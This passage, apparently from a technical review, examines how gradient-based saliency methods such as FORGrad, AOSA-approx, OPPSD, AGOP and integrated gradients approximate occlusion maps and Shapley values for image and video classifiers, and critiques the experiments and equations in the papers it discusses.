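A second-order correction can work when the activation functions are smooth. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) trains networks with SoftPlus, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. If we replace the ReLU in the first example with SoftPlus at β = 0.9, removing both pixels causes a true drop of 0.67. The one-gradient estimate is 0.92, and the second-order correction reduces it to 0.68. ReLU bends at a single point, whereas SoftPlus bends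 gradually over a wide range of inputs, so its curvature at the original image carries information about the rest of the line.

Even then, the correction gives up most of the speed. Unlike the first-order estimate, the second-order term depends on pairs of pixels, so each patch needs its own calculation. The standard method multiplies the matrix H by the patch's pixel changes, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. Doing this for 4,356 patches would usually be slower than running the classifier on 4,356 occluded images.

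### High-frequency noise from pooling and strides

Single-pixel gradient maps often look grainy because their scores change sharply from one pixel to the next. Muzellec and colleagues measured this graininess with the Fourier transform, which separates gradual (low-frequency) variation across a map from rapid (high-frequency) variation. On average over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps contained more high-frequency variation than maps from occlusion, RISE and similar methods.

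They traced much of it to the layers that shrink the feature maps. A 2 × 2 max-pooling step passes the gradient back to only one of four values, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling gives each value a quarter of the gradient. Strided convolutions, which move their filter by more than one position at a time, cause a similar pattern. With a filter three values wide and a stride of 2, the inputs along a row alternate between contributing to one output and to two.

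Replacing max pooling with average pooling in ResNet-50 clearly reduced the high frequencies. An untrained ResNet-50 had a profile much like the trained one, which suggests that the profile comes from the architecture rather than training. In VGG-16, increasing the max-pooling stride from 1 to 2 produced more high-frequency variation, but increasing it to 4 made little further difference.

The checkerboard is still correct for tiny changes to the image, but not for a patch that flips the pooling switches.

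Muzellec and colleagues proposed removing the high frequencies from the gradient before computing the map, a method they call FORGrad. To check whether this damages the first-order approximation, they added various offsets to the image and predicted the new output with the original gradient and with filtered ones. Filtering hardly increased the error, whereas shuffled, random or all-zero gradients gave much larger errors. They concluded that the high frequencies carry little information. The test did not use occluding patches, so it doesn't show that either gradient predicts the effect of occlusion well.

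They chose how much to filter by maximising the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images, separately for each network and method. The table shows the same score on 1,280 other images, before and after filtering. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
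| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Occlusion (no filtering) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| RISE (no filtering) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering helped most on ResNet-50, but it made integrated gradients score worse on ConvNeXt. On ResNet-50, gradient × input scored as well as occlusion before filtering and better afterwards, so the improvement doesn't show that it agreed more closely with the occlusion map.

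Muzellec and colleagues also ran a second test, μFidelity, which comes closer to measuring agreement. It hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with the scores of the hidden pixels. Gradient × input scored 0.36 on ResNet-50 both before and after filtering. They argue that the test favours grainy maps, because random grainy maps scored 0.31 and random smooth ones 0.14. That bias may have hidden an improvement, but the result gives no evidence that filtered gradients predict the effects of occlusion better than unfiltered ones.

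Filtering should also matter less for larger patches, because summing over the patch already evens out much of the checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Some of the pattern can remain if the image has fine texture, because the estimate multiplies each gradient value by the change in that pixel.

### What smoothing leaves out

Mehrpanah and colleagues, by contrast, argue that much of the graininess reflects how the classifier itself behaves, so removing it makes the explanation less faithful. They argue that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs, a network whose output changes sharply with the pixel values also has a gradient that varies sharply across the image. Their proof relies on an idealised theory of very wide networks, so they also tested the prediction experimentally.

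They measured graininess by "expected frequency", the average of the frequencies in a map, each weighted by its strength. They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks with SoftPlus at different values of β on small and medium-sized image collections, using ten random seeds for each. Expected frequency rose with β, so sharper activation functions gave grainier gradients. To keep the networks comparable, they stopped training at a fixed accuracy, which was only 60 per cent for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Without this limit, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy.

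Smoothing a map after training has a different drawback. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier rather than the original. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a version a surrogate, and they define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original classifier and the surrogate, summed over the data. The surrogate is usually not available as a separate function, so they estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency.

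The table gives their results, multiplied by 10,000, for a network trained on Imagenette. Each cell shows the expected frequency, then the estimated gap.

| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390, gap 0 | 0.202, gap 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, gap 0.104 | 0.196, gap 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396, gap 0.007 | 0.205, gap 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293, gap 0.097 | 0.177, gap 0.025 |

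SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's maps smoother but produced a large gap. The SoftPlus network's plain gradient was smoother still, with no gap, because the network was smoother. This is a good argument for changing the network when a user can choose how to train it. It doesn't help explain a ReLU network already in use, because the SoftPlus network is a different classifier.

The gap is a weak measure of faithfulness for occlusion. It is zero by definition for the plain gradient, even though the plain gradient misses the entire effect of removing both pixels in the saturated example above. Averaging over noise wide enough to reach the sloping part of that function would give both pixels a positive score, which is closer to the truth but makes the gap larger than zero. The frequency-based estimate also can't distinguish a map from its mirror image, because both have the same frequencies.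 It gives a gap of zero even though the mirrored map highlights the wrong side of the image.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers mix information between tokens, with weights that depend on the image. Vision transformers have no max pooling, and filtering helped them less. On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an expected frequency of 0.222 for a vision transformer's plain gradient and 0.263 for ResNet-50's. SmoothGrad changed the transformer's value by 0.001 and ResNet-50's by 0.017.

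The theory does not fully carry over to transformers. It predicts a smoother gradient with GELU, a smooth activation function, than with ReLU, but of two vision transformers trained from scratch, the one with ReLU had the slightly smoother gradient.

Transformer gradients have their own artefacts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how parts of training images influence predictions, compares a vision transformer with two ResNets and finds that only the transformer's maps consistently show a grid of patches. The paper attributes the grid to the first layer, which processes each patch separately, so the gradient also passes back through each patch separately. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) suggest that Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, can produce artefacts aligned with those windows.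 Across eight networks and 13 attribution methods, they also found that rankings of methods established on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

A transformer's logits are curved even between kinks, because several of its operations multiply or divide quantities that both depend on the image. Attention, for example, multiplies its weights by the tokens' contents. Mehri and colleagues prove that for a product of two locally linear functions, the first-order scores, including those for bias terms, add up to twice the output. The product of two pixels had the same problem. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread, instead makes the estimate too small. Doubling or halving all of a token's values barely changes the result, so the first-order estimate for setting them all to zero is close to zero.

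To correct this, Mehri and colleagues treat the attention weights, the spread used in layer normalisation and part of the activation function as constants during the backward pass. They tested the change by removing the parts of the image with the highest attribution first and measuring how much the classifier's performance dropped, so a higher score is better. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the score for gradient × input rose from 34.4 to 38.6, compared with 26.5 for removing parts in random order. On medical X-rays, the gradient × input score fell from 25.5 to 21.6. Methods that also use gradients from inside the network improved much more.

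Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from a similar idea and write each layer as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. The layer's derivative then has two parts, the matrix itself and the change in the matrix with the input. They discard the second part, which they regard as unstable. For a ReLU layer, that part is zero. They then average the first part over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image to remove the grid. On four vision transformers, their method's highest-scoring location fell inside the object in 51 to 66 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 33 per cent for gradient × input.

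That test measures whether a map finds the object, not whether it predicts the effect of occlusion. Covering part of an image changes a transformer's attention weights, and an exact occlusion map includes the effects of that change. Holding those weights fixed removes a source of instability, but the resulting map is no longer a first-order estimate of what occlusion would do.

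## How do the estimates handle realistic replacement values and colour changes?

A grey or black square often changes the pixels a lot, and the one-gradient estimate is least reliable for large changes. Filling a patch with what its surroundings suggest usually changes the pixels less, so the estimate should be more reliable with realistic replacement values. Many fillings are plausible, so prediction difference analysis averages the classifier's output over samples of them, which makes it the slowest of the methods described earlier. Zhou and Kainz, and later Uchiyama and colleagues, reduced that average to a single gradient. A method from 2021 avoids choosing a replacement value and measures how strongly the output responds to a colour change in any direction.

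### Moving the average inside the softmax

Zhou and Kainz replace the arithmetic mean of the class probabilities from the fillings with a normalised geometric mean. For each class, they raise the class's probability under each filling to the power of that filling's likelihood, then multiply the results together. They divide each product by the sum of the products over all classes, so that the final values add up to one.

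The softmax makes this mean easy to calculate. For any one filling, p(c) equals exp z(c) divided by a total that is the same for every class. The geometric mean of the exponentials is the exponential of the mean logit, and the totals cancel in the normalisation. This leaves

**p(c without the patch) ≈ softmax(mean logits), read off at class c.**

The arithmetic and geometric means can differ noticeably. Suppose a classifier has two classes whose logits differ by 4, which gives the first class a probability of 0.982. Of two equally likely fillings for a patch, one leaves the difference at 4 and the other changes it to −2, which lowers the probability to 0.119. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 0.551. The renormalised geometric mean, which corresponds to the mean logit difference of 1, is 0.731. The weight of evidence for the patch is 5.5 bits with the arithmetic mean and 4.3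 bits with the geometric mean.

Zhou and Kainz show that, for two classes, the geometric version exaggerates the classifier's confidence when the classifier favours the same class for every filling. They also argue that the two means agree to first order. Their proof uses the approximation log p ≈ p − 1 for both classes, but this is accurate only for probabilities near 1, and the two classes' probabilities cannot both be near 1. The conclusion still holds when the probability varies little between fillings, because the means then differ only by second-order terms.

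### Pushing the average down to the pixels

Averaging the logits still takes one forward pass per sampled filling. To avoid this, Zhou and Kainz examined whether each layer's average output equals its output for the average input. If this were true of every layer, one could average the fillings and run the network once on the result.

For linear layers, including convolutions, fully connected layers and batch normalisation, the average output over the replacement values exactly equals the output for the average input. For a ReLU, Zhou and Kainz assume that the input is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They quote a known result that the error from using the average input is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, when μ is zero, and that it becomes negligible when μ is large compared with σ. Under the same assumption, the error is 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation from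 zero and less than 0.01σ when it is two away. The approximation therefore fails mainly at ReLUs that some replacement values turn on and others turn off. The same kind of switching causes the errors in the one-gradient estimate.

Max pooling belongs to a larger family of functions that return the largest of k linear expressions. For these functions, Zhou and Kainz correctly conclude that the error is small when the variance of the expressions is small, but the limit they derive doesn't show this. Their upper limit on the error is log k + ½σ², where σ² is the largest variance among the expressions. It is still log k when all the fillings are identical and the error is zero, because they set a free constant in the proof to 1 "without loss of generality". Choosing the constant to suit σ gives a limit of σ√(2 log k), which shrinks to zero as the variance does.

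They also checked the assumption on real networks. They filled a 10 × 10 patch in the top left corner of one ImageNet photograph with 160 samples and recorded the inputs to the ReLUs after two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Most inputs varied little compared with their means. This is an easy test because the corner of a photograph seldom contains the object and because it leaves out all the earlier layers. A patch over a dog's face would probably make many more ReLUs switch on or off as the filling changed.

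The resulting method needs one forward pass per patch. It fills the patch with the conditional mean, the average of all fillings given the surrounding pixels, and records the fall in the log-odds. For a normal distribution, the conditional mean is a linear prediction from the visible pixels nearby. In a patch of grass, it produces a smooth green without blades. An average of plausible images may not be plausible itself, so the method loses some of the realism that motivated the sampling. Zhou and Kainz criticise the original method because normal distributions describe natural images poorly and because it predicts from the immediate neighbourhood only, but their own version has both weaknesses.

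### Testing the one-pass version

To measure the error, Zhou and Kainz chose 200 random images and one fixed patch position. They compared AlexNet's probability for the mean filling with its average probability over 500 sampled fillings. The difference was very close to zero for more than half of the images, and larger differences were progressively rarer.

This result is less informative than it looks, because they did not report how much covering the patch changed the probability. If the change was small, the sampled average and the one-pass result would both be close to the original probability, and a method that always predicted no change would also have an error close to zero. A stronger test would compare the error with the size of the drop in probability and include positions on the object.

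The speed-up is clearer. With 10 × 10 windows, the one-pass version was about ten times faster than the original with ten samples per window, as expected from replacing ten forward passes with one. It is still slow. A VGG-16 heatmap would take about 16 minutes, a tenth of the 159 minutes calculated earlier.

Zhou and Kainz also compared VGG-16 heatmaps from the original method and the one-pass version by eye, for five correctly classified photographs. For a husky, both methods marked the ears and nose as evidence for the class and the forehead as evidence against it. For a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave its highest scores to a stretch of wall, but the one-pass version did not. Zhou and Kainz suspected that sampling noise caused the difference. When they replaced the conditional mean with the average of ten sampled fillings, the wall reappeared as evidence. For one window in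 another image, the gap between the two methods' probabilities fluctuated strongly with only a few samples.

Zhou and Kainz conclude that the original heatmaps are noisier. Noise alone may not explain the wall's high score, because each pixel's score averages up to 100 overlapping windows, each with its own samples, which should remove much of the random error. The average of ten samples leaves a faint texture in the patch that the conditional mean lacks. If VGG-16 responds to that texture, the high score is a real effect of sampled fillings, and the smoother map misses part of what prediction difference analysis measures. Zhou and Kainz did not compare full heatmaps numerically, so their results don't settle the question.

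### The final step to one gradient

The last simplification is the one-gradient estimate with the conditional mean x̄(i) as the replacement value:

**estimated drop in p(c) = Σ g(i) × (x(i) − x̄(i)), summed over the hidden values.**

One gradient is still enough for the whole image, but each pixel's replacement now depends on which patch covers it. The table of running totals therefore no longer works, and each patch needs its own calculation of the conditional mean. Predicting the 300 colour values in each 10 × 10 window from the 672 values around it in an 18 × 18 region takes about 9.3 billion multiplications over all windows, fewer than the about 15.5 billion in one forward pass of VGG-16.

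Zhou and Kainz compared this version with their one-pass version on the same photographs. This version picked out some important features, but they judged the results "too noisy" to interpret easily and thought this would make the method less useful.

This version also uses the probability p(c) instead of the log-odds, but that can't cause the noise. The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of p(c) divided by p(c)(1 − p(c)), so using the log-odds would multiply the whole map by one constant and leave its pattern unchanged.

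A more likely cause is the replacement value itself. The surroundings predict the gradual variation in a patch fairly well but not its fine detail, so x − x̄ is mostly fine detail. Multiplying it by the gradient and summing picks out the gradient's rapid variation, much of which is a checkerboard pattern caused by pooling and strides. With a uniform grey patch, x − v usually varies more gradually, so more of this pattern cancels in the sum. Realistic replacement values change the pixels less, but they make the estimate depend more on the least reliable part of the gradient.

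Zhou and Kainz point out that including x − x̄ improves on a plain gradient map by giving more weight to pixels that are hard to predict from their context, as full prediction difference analysis does.

### Averaging over samples without extra runs

Uchiyama and colleagues arrive at almost the same formula for video by a shorter route. They average the one-gradient estimate itself over the sampled fillings, and because that estimate is linear in the replacement values, only the mean filling μ(i) remains:

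**average drop ≈ Σ g(i) × (x(i) − μ(i)), summed over the hidden values.**

This makes the geometric mean unnecessary. The number of samples no longer affects the cost either, because the method never draws any.

The formula does not account for how widely the fillings vary. Suppose the output is 4x(1 − x), where x is the value of a single pixel. At x = 0.5, the output is 1. If the plausible fillings are black (0) and white (1) with equal probability, either one reduces the output to 0, so the average drop is 1. But the mean filling is 0.5, which equals the original value, so the formula estimates a drop of zero.

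Uchiyama and colleagues also calculate the mean differently. Zhou and Kainz fitted their normal distributions to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, whereas Uchiyama and colleagues average patches from a slightly enlarged region around the hidden patch. Their x − μ therefore measures the contrast between a patch and its close surroundings, which tends to be large at edges. They suggest that their approximation emphasises edges, and the factor x − μ explains this better than their own explanation, the partial derivative, which they compare to an edge filter. That derivative describes how the class score changes with a pixel's value, not how brightness changes across the image.

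### The added ReLU and its sign

The full method, called AOSA-approx, is the variant mentioned earlier that is meant to count only the pixels whose replacement would lower the output. To do this, Uchiyama and colleagues apply a ReLU to each pixel's term before adding the terms up. Their equation for the score is

S = Σ −ReLU(g(i) × (μ(i) − x(i))).

The sign in the printed equation does not match the description in the text. The product g(i) × (μ(i) − x(i)) estimates how much the output changes when the mean replaces the pixel. The ReLU keeps only positive products, where the replacement raises the output, so the equation keeps the pixels that count against the class and gives them negative scores. Moving the minus sign inside the ReLU corrects this and gives Σ ReLU(g(i) × (x(i) − μ(i))).

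For the four-pixel grey patch in the earlier worked example, the corrected equation gives 0.10 and the printed one gives −0.06. The printed equation is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the ReLU as passing only positive responses.

Even with the right sign, the score does not estimate the drop in the output, and the mismatch is largest where the gradient is noisy. One of the masks that Uchiyama and colleagues used hides 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels over 16 frames, or 12,288 values. If the terms were independent noise centred on zero, they would mostly cancel in an ordinary sum. The ReLU removes the negative terms, so nothing would cancel and the total would be about 44 times the typical size of the ordinary sum. A region with large but contradictory gradients can therefore score highly even if hiding it has no effect.

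### How AOSA-approx compares with occlusion

Uchiyama and colleagues tested the method on three sets of short videos of human actions. AOSA, the slower version, runs the network once for each mask. Ordinary occlusion uses a fixed block that does not follow the motion. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

| Collection and network | AOSA | AOSA-approx | Ordinary occlusion |
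|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, R3D | 0.489 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| UCF101, R(2+1)D | 0.507 | 0.460 | 0.419 |
| Kinetics-700, R3D | 0.282 | 0.234 | 0.261 |
| Kinetics-700, R(2+1)D | 0.312 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Kinetics-400, TimeSFormer | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.003 |

AOSA-approx scored lower than AOSA on the first four rows and slightly higher on the last two. Uchiyama and colleagues write that their method still outperforms conventional methods when approximated, but on Kinetics-700 ordinary occlusion did better than AOSA-approx with both networks.

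On R3D, the highest point of the map fell on or near the person performing the action more often with AOSA-approx (0.763) than with AOSA (0.682). This is useful only if the network relies on the person rather than the background.

None of these scores measures how closely the AOSA and AOSA-approx maps agree. Uchiyama and colleagues define AOSA as setting the hidden pixels to zero, while AOSA-approx replaces them with the local mean and adds the ReLU. The two maps would therefore differ even if the Taylor expansion were exact. Their ablation test separates these effects by removing parts of the method in turn. The results are for R3D on UCF101.

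| Version of AOSA-approx | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither local mean nor ReLU | 0.304 | 0.489 |
| ReLU only | 0.342 | 0.547 |
| Local mean only | 0.318 | 0.622 |
| Both | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Only the two versions without the ReLU estimate a drop in the output, and they score 0.304 and 0.318, far below AOSA's 0.489. When the local mean is used, adding the ReLU closes about two thirds of the remaining gap. The good results of AOSA-approx therefore depend heavily on the ReLU, even though with it the method no longer estimates the drop it was meant to approximate. Using the local mean without the ReLU helped the map find people but hardly changed the other score.

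The time saving was modest. On R3D, AOSA took 0.728 seconds per map with 196 masks and 2.548 with 784, while AOSA-approx took 0.302 and 1.028. Each extra mask therefore adds about 3.1 milliseconds to AOSA and about 1.2 to AOSA-approx, so AOSA-approx still spends most of its time handling the masks one by one. The advantage would be larger against a version of AOSA that samples its fillings, since ten samples per mask would require ten times as many forward passes.

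### Colour changes in every direction

Any replacement value moves a pixel's colour in one direction. In *One-Step Pixel-Level Perturbation-Based Saliency Detector*, Kim, Cho and Chung (2021) argue that this can underestimate a pixel's importance, as when a replacement that darkens pixels creates a bias against dark objects. Their method, OPPSD, considers all colour changes at once.

Let g be the gradient at one pixel, with one entry each for red, green and blue, and let Δ be a small change in those three values. The first-order change in the output is g(R)Δ(R) + g(G)Δ(G) + g(B)Δ(B). If g = (1, −1, 0), then to first order, changing all three values by the same amount has no effect because the red and green terms cancel, but raising red by 0.1 and lowering green by 0.1 increases the output by 0.2. A test that only brightened or darkened the pixel would miss this dependence on colour.

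Kim and colleagues square the effect of changing each pixel alone and add up the squares over a 7 × 7 window. Up to a constant factor, the result is

S(Δ) ≈ ΔᵀJΔ, with J = Σ ggᵀ over the pixels in the window.

The outer product ggᵀ is a 3 × 3 table of every product of two entries of g. The eigenvalues of J describe how strongly the output responds along three perpendicular directions in colour space, including the directions of strongest and weakest response. OPPSD uses them to compute one score per pixel, with three alternative formulas borrowed from corner detection methods. The score can be the smallest eigenvalue, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues), or Noble's criterion, which divides the determinant of J (the product of the eigenvalues) by its trace (their sum).

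The table shows how the scores change as a window gains pixels with different gradients.

| Gradients in the window | Eigenvalues of J | Smallest | Frobenius | Noble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |

Two of the three scores are zero unless the output responds to every colour direction. If all 49 pixels in a window had the gradient (1, −1, 0), the classifier would be very sensitive to the contrast between red and green, but both scores would be zero. Only the Frobenius norm avoids this kind of underestimate, which Kim and colleagues set out to prevent.

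The Frobenius version, however, is close to a blurred map of squared gradients. The trace of J is the sum of the squared gradients in the window, and for a 3 × 3 matrix of this kind the Frobenius norm is always between 58 and 100 per cent of the trace. Like a plain gradient map, the Frobenius version also doesn't account for limits on how far each pixel can change, such as the fact that a white pixel can't become any whiter.

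### What the OPPSD experiments show

Kim and colleagues tested OPPSD on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In one test, they removed the pixels that each map ranked as least important, which should change the output little if the map is good. On ImageNet, two other gradient methods, FullGrad and VarGrad, did better than OPPSD with ResNet-50. OPPSD did best with the transformer, but that comparison excluded FullGrad, which works only on convolutional networks.

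OPPSD was also tested with ROAR, which removes the pixels ranked most important from the training and test images, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. OPPSD caused the steepest loss in four of six combinations of network and dataset. The exceptions were ResNet-50 on food and bird photographs.

The comparison probably favours OPPSD somewhat, because Kim and colleagues averaged the competing methods' scores over the three colour channels before taking the absolute value. A gradient of (1, −1, 0) then becomes zero, so averaging removes the opposing colour effects that OPPSD preserves. Adding the absolute values, or taking the largest as Simonyan and colleagues did, would have tested the plain gradient more fairly.

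Kim and colleagues ran an ablation test to show that both the window and the eigenvalues matter. To test the eigenvalues alone, they reduced the window to one pixel and kept Noble's criterion. As they define the window, this test cannot show whether the eigenvalues matter, because a single outer product has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Its determinant is therefore zero, and every pixel should score exactly zero. They nevertheless report that this version did better than the one that used only the window. Rounding errors may explain this, since they tend to be larger where the gradient is larger and could rank the pixels roughly by gradient size.

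They tested the window alone by averaging the gradient itself, so positive and negative values cancelled. They did not test an average of squared gradients, which would have shown whether OPPSD needs the eigenvalues. The three scores performed similarly, even though two of them treat one-directional sensitivity very differently. This suggests that squaring and blurring account for most of the benefit.

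OPPSD is nearly as fast as the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, its three versions processed between 193 and 208 images per second, compared with 228 for the plain gradient, 36 for FullGrad and 9 for integrated gradients. On the transformer, OPPSD processed 74 to 77 images per second and the plain gradient 80.

Kim and colleagues did not compare OPPSD with any exact perturbation map, so the benchmarks show only that the maps rank pixels usefully. An exact map for their definition can be computed by changing each pixel in turn by a chosen Δ, running the classifier, squaring the change in its output and adding up the squares over the window. This takes 50,176 forward passes for each colour direction in a 224 × 224 image, but a few images would be enough to check whether the approximation holds for changes of realistic size.

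### Outer products averaged over training images

Work from 2026 uses the average gradient outer product, a matrix M with one row and one column for each input value. Its entry for values i and j is the mean of g(i)g(j) over the training data, where g(i) is the gradient with respect to value i. Earlier research had linked this matrix to the features that neural networks learn. For 224 × 224 colour images, M has about 22.7 billion entries and would take up about 91 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

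*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) keeps only the diagonal of the average gradient outer product (AGOP). The diagonal holds the mean squared derivative with respect to each input value and takes up about 600 kilobytes. The "weighted" version multiplies the absolute gradient for an image by the square root of the diagonal, scaled to a maximum of 1, which favours pixels that mattered across the training set. The "global" version shows the diagonal itself, so the map is the same for every image.

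Katakam tested both on 8 × 8 greyscale images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class, and on rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects. The table shows the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Plain gradient | Weighted | Global | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added to the background | 0.201 | 0.314 | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
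| Shape multiplied with the background | 0.090 | 0.204 | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moved and rotated | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| Rendered scenes, ResNet-18 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

The averages helped when the shape always appeared in the same place. When its position varied, the global map was nearly useless and the weighted map barely improved on the plain gradient. Katakam reports that the findings carry over to the rendered scenes, where the weighted map scored 18 per cent higher than integrated gradients, but both scored below a random map. SmoothGrad scored highest on these scenes, at 0.179. The position of objects also varies in ordinary photographs, so the small images with a fixed shape are a poor guide to how the method would perform on photographs.

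The diagonal also discards the products of different colours that OPPSD relies on. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which deals with tabular data, keeps these off-diagonal entries. It multiplies the gradient by a version of M that keeps only its leading eigenvectors, then applies gradient × input. For a linear model with one output, this only rescales the exact occlusion scores, because every gradient is the same list of weights. For other models, it replaces the slope at the input with a mixture of slopes from the training data, so the result no longer estimates the effect of removing a feature.

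*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) uses the full matrix M for climate forecasts with 2,162 input values. It multiplies the square root of M by the difference between the input and the average input. Preparing the matrix took 188 seconds, and each explanation then took about 0.005 seconds, as long as computing one gradient. For one extreme El Niño event, the patterns were smoother than those of integrated gradients and changed less between similar inputs.

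The patterns from Hui and colleagues' method mean something different from occlusion scores. In their example, the function x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), the method returns (1, −1), the direction in which the output changes fastest. Integrated gradients return (1, 1), which is the exact occlusion map, because setting either value to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1. Hui and colleagues count this result as a failure because moving the input in that direction leaves the output unchanged.

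## How do gradients averaged along a path approximate Shapley values?

A single gradient measures the slope of the classifier's output only at the original image. In the saturated example, that slope is zero even though the output depends on both pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method averages the slope over a series of images between a replacement image and the original. It usually takes 20 to 300 backward passes, and its scores are closely related to Shapley values.

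### Averaging along a straight line

Let v be the replacement image, often all black. For a fraction t between 0 and 1, the image v + t(x − v) is a faded copy of x, which equals v at t = 0 and x at t = 1. Write g(i, t) for the derivative of f with respect to colour value i at that faded image. The score is

**IG(i) = (x(i) − v(i)) × ∫₀¹ g(i, t) dt.**

The scores add up to f(x) − f(v), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate Σ g(i, t)(x(i) − v(i)) as the image fades in. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives both the sum of all the scores and the total change in the output, f(x) − f(v), so the two are equal. This proof needs no second derivatives, so it covers networks with ReLUs and max pooling.

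Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores over the whole image. The scores under a patch do not generally add up to the patch's occlusion effect, because the other pixels also change along the path. Averaging gradients along a line on which only the patch changes would give that effect exactly, but each patch would need its own line. One forward pass on the occluded image gives the same effect directly.

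Computers replace the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a replacement image v and a number of steps m.
2. For k = 1 to m, compute the gradient at the faded image v + (k/m)(x − v).
3. Average the m gradients and multiply the result by x − v.
4. Add up all the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(v). If they differ too much, increase m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The check can reveal an error in the scores for the saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂). With m = 20 and a black replacement, nine of the points lie on the sloping half of the line and the tenth lies exactly on the kink. If the software treats the slope there as zero, each pixel scores 0.45 and the total is 0.9 instead of 1. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would give exactly 1. A map can still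 be wrong when its total is correct, because errors in different pixels can cancel.

### From random masks to a uniform fade

A Shapley value averages the effect of revealing a pixel over all orders in which the pixels could appear. One way to produce a random order is to let each pixel appear at its own random time between 0 and 1. If pixel i appears at time t, every other pixel is already visible with probability t. The average over orders therefore becomes an average over t:

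**Shapley(i) = ∫₀¹ E[effect of revealing i when each other pixel is visible with probability t] dt.**

Guillermo Owen published this result in 1972. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses it to estimate Shapley values from random subsets of features. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) refines the sampling. Its estimator evaluates the average effect at 11 or 21 values of t and spreads the samples more evenly over small and large subsets.

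Integrated gradients replaces the randomly masked images at t in Owen's formula with their average, a single uniformly faded image. It also replaces the effect of switching pixel i from v(i) to x(i) with the slope at the faded image times x(i) − v(i).

The first substitution moves an average inside the network, as Zhou and Kainz did with their fillings, and it causes errors for the same reason. Some masks turn on ReLUs that others leave off. Masking random single pixels covers a photograph with black specks, which can strongly activate filters that detect edges and fine texture, whereas fading the photograph adds no specks. Integrated gradients and pixel-level Shapley values therefore probably differ a good deal on an ordinary image classifier.

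Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version of the problem for which integrated gradients is exact. They split each pixel's change into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, the sum of the Shapley values for a pixel's steps approaches that pixel's integrated gradient, provided that f is smooth. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) calls this limit "perfect sampling", because a random fraction t of so many small steps contains almost exactly a fraction t of every pixel's change. Economists call the result the Aumann–Shapley value and use it to divide costs.

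### When the two agree

The table compares the scores of two pixels under four methods, with a replacement value of zero. The fourth function comes from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026).

| Output and starting point | Single-pixel occlusion | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1/3, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/4 |
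| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
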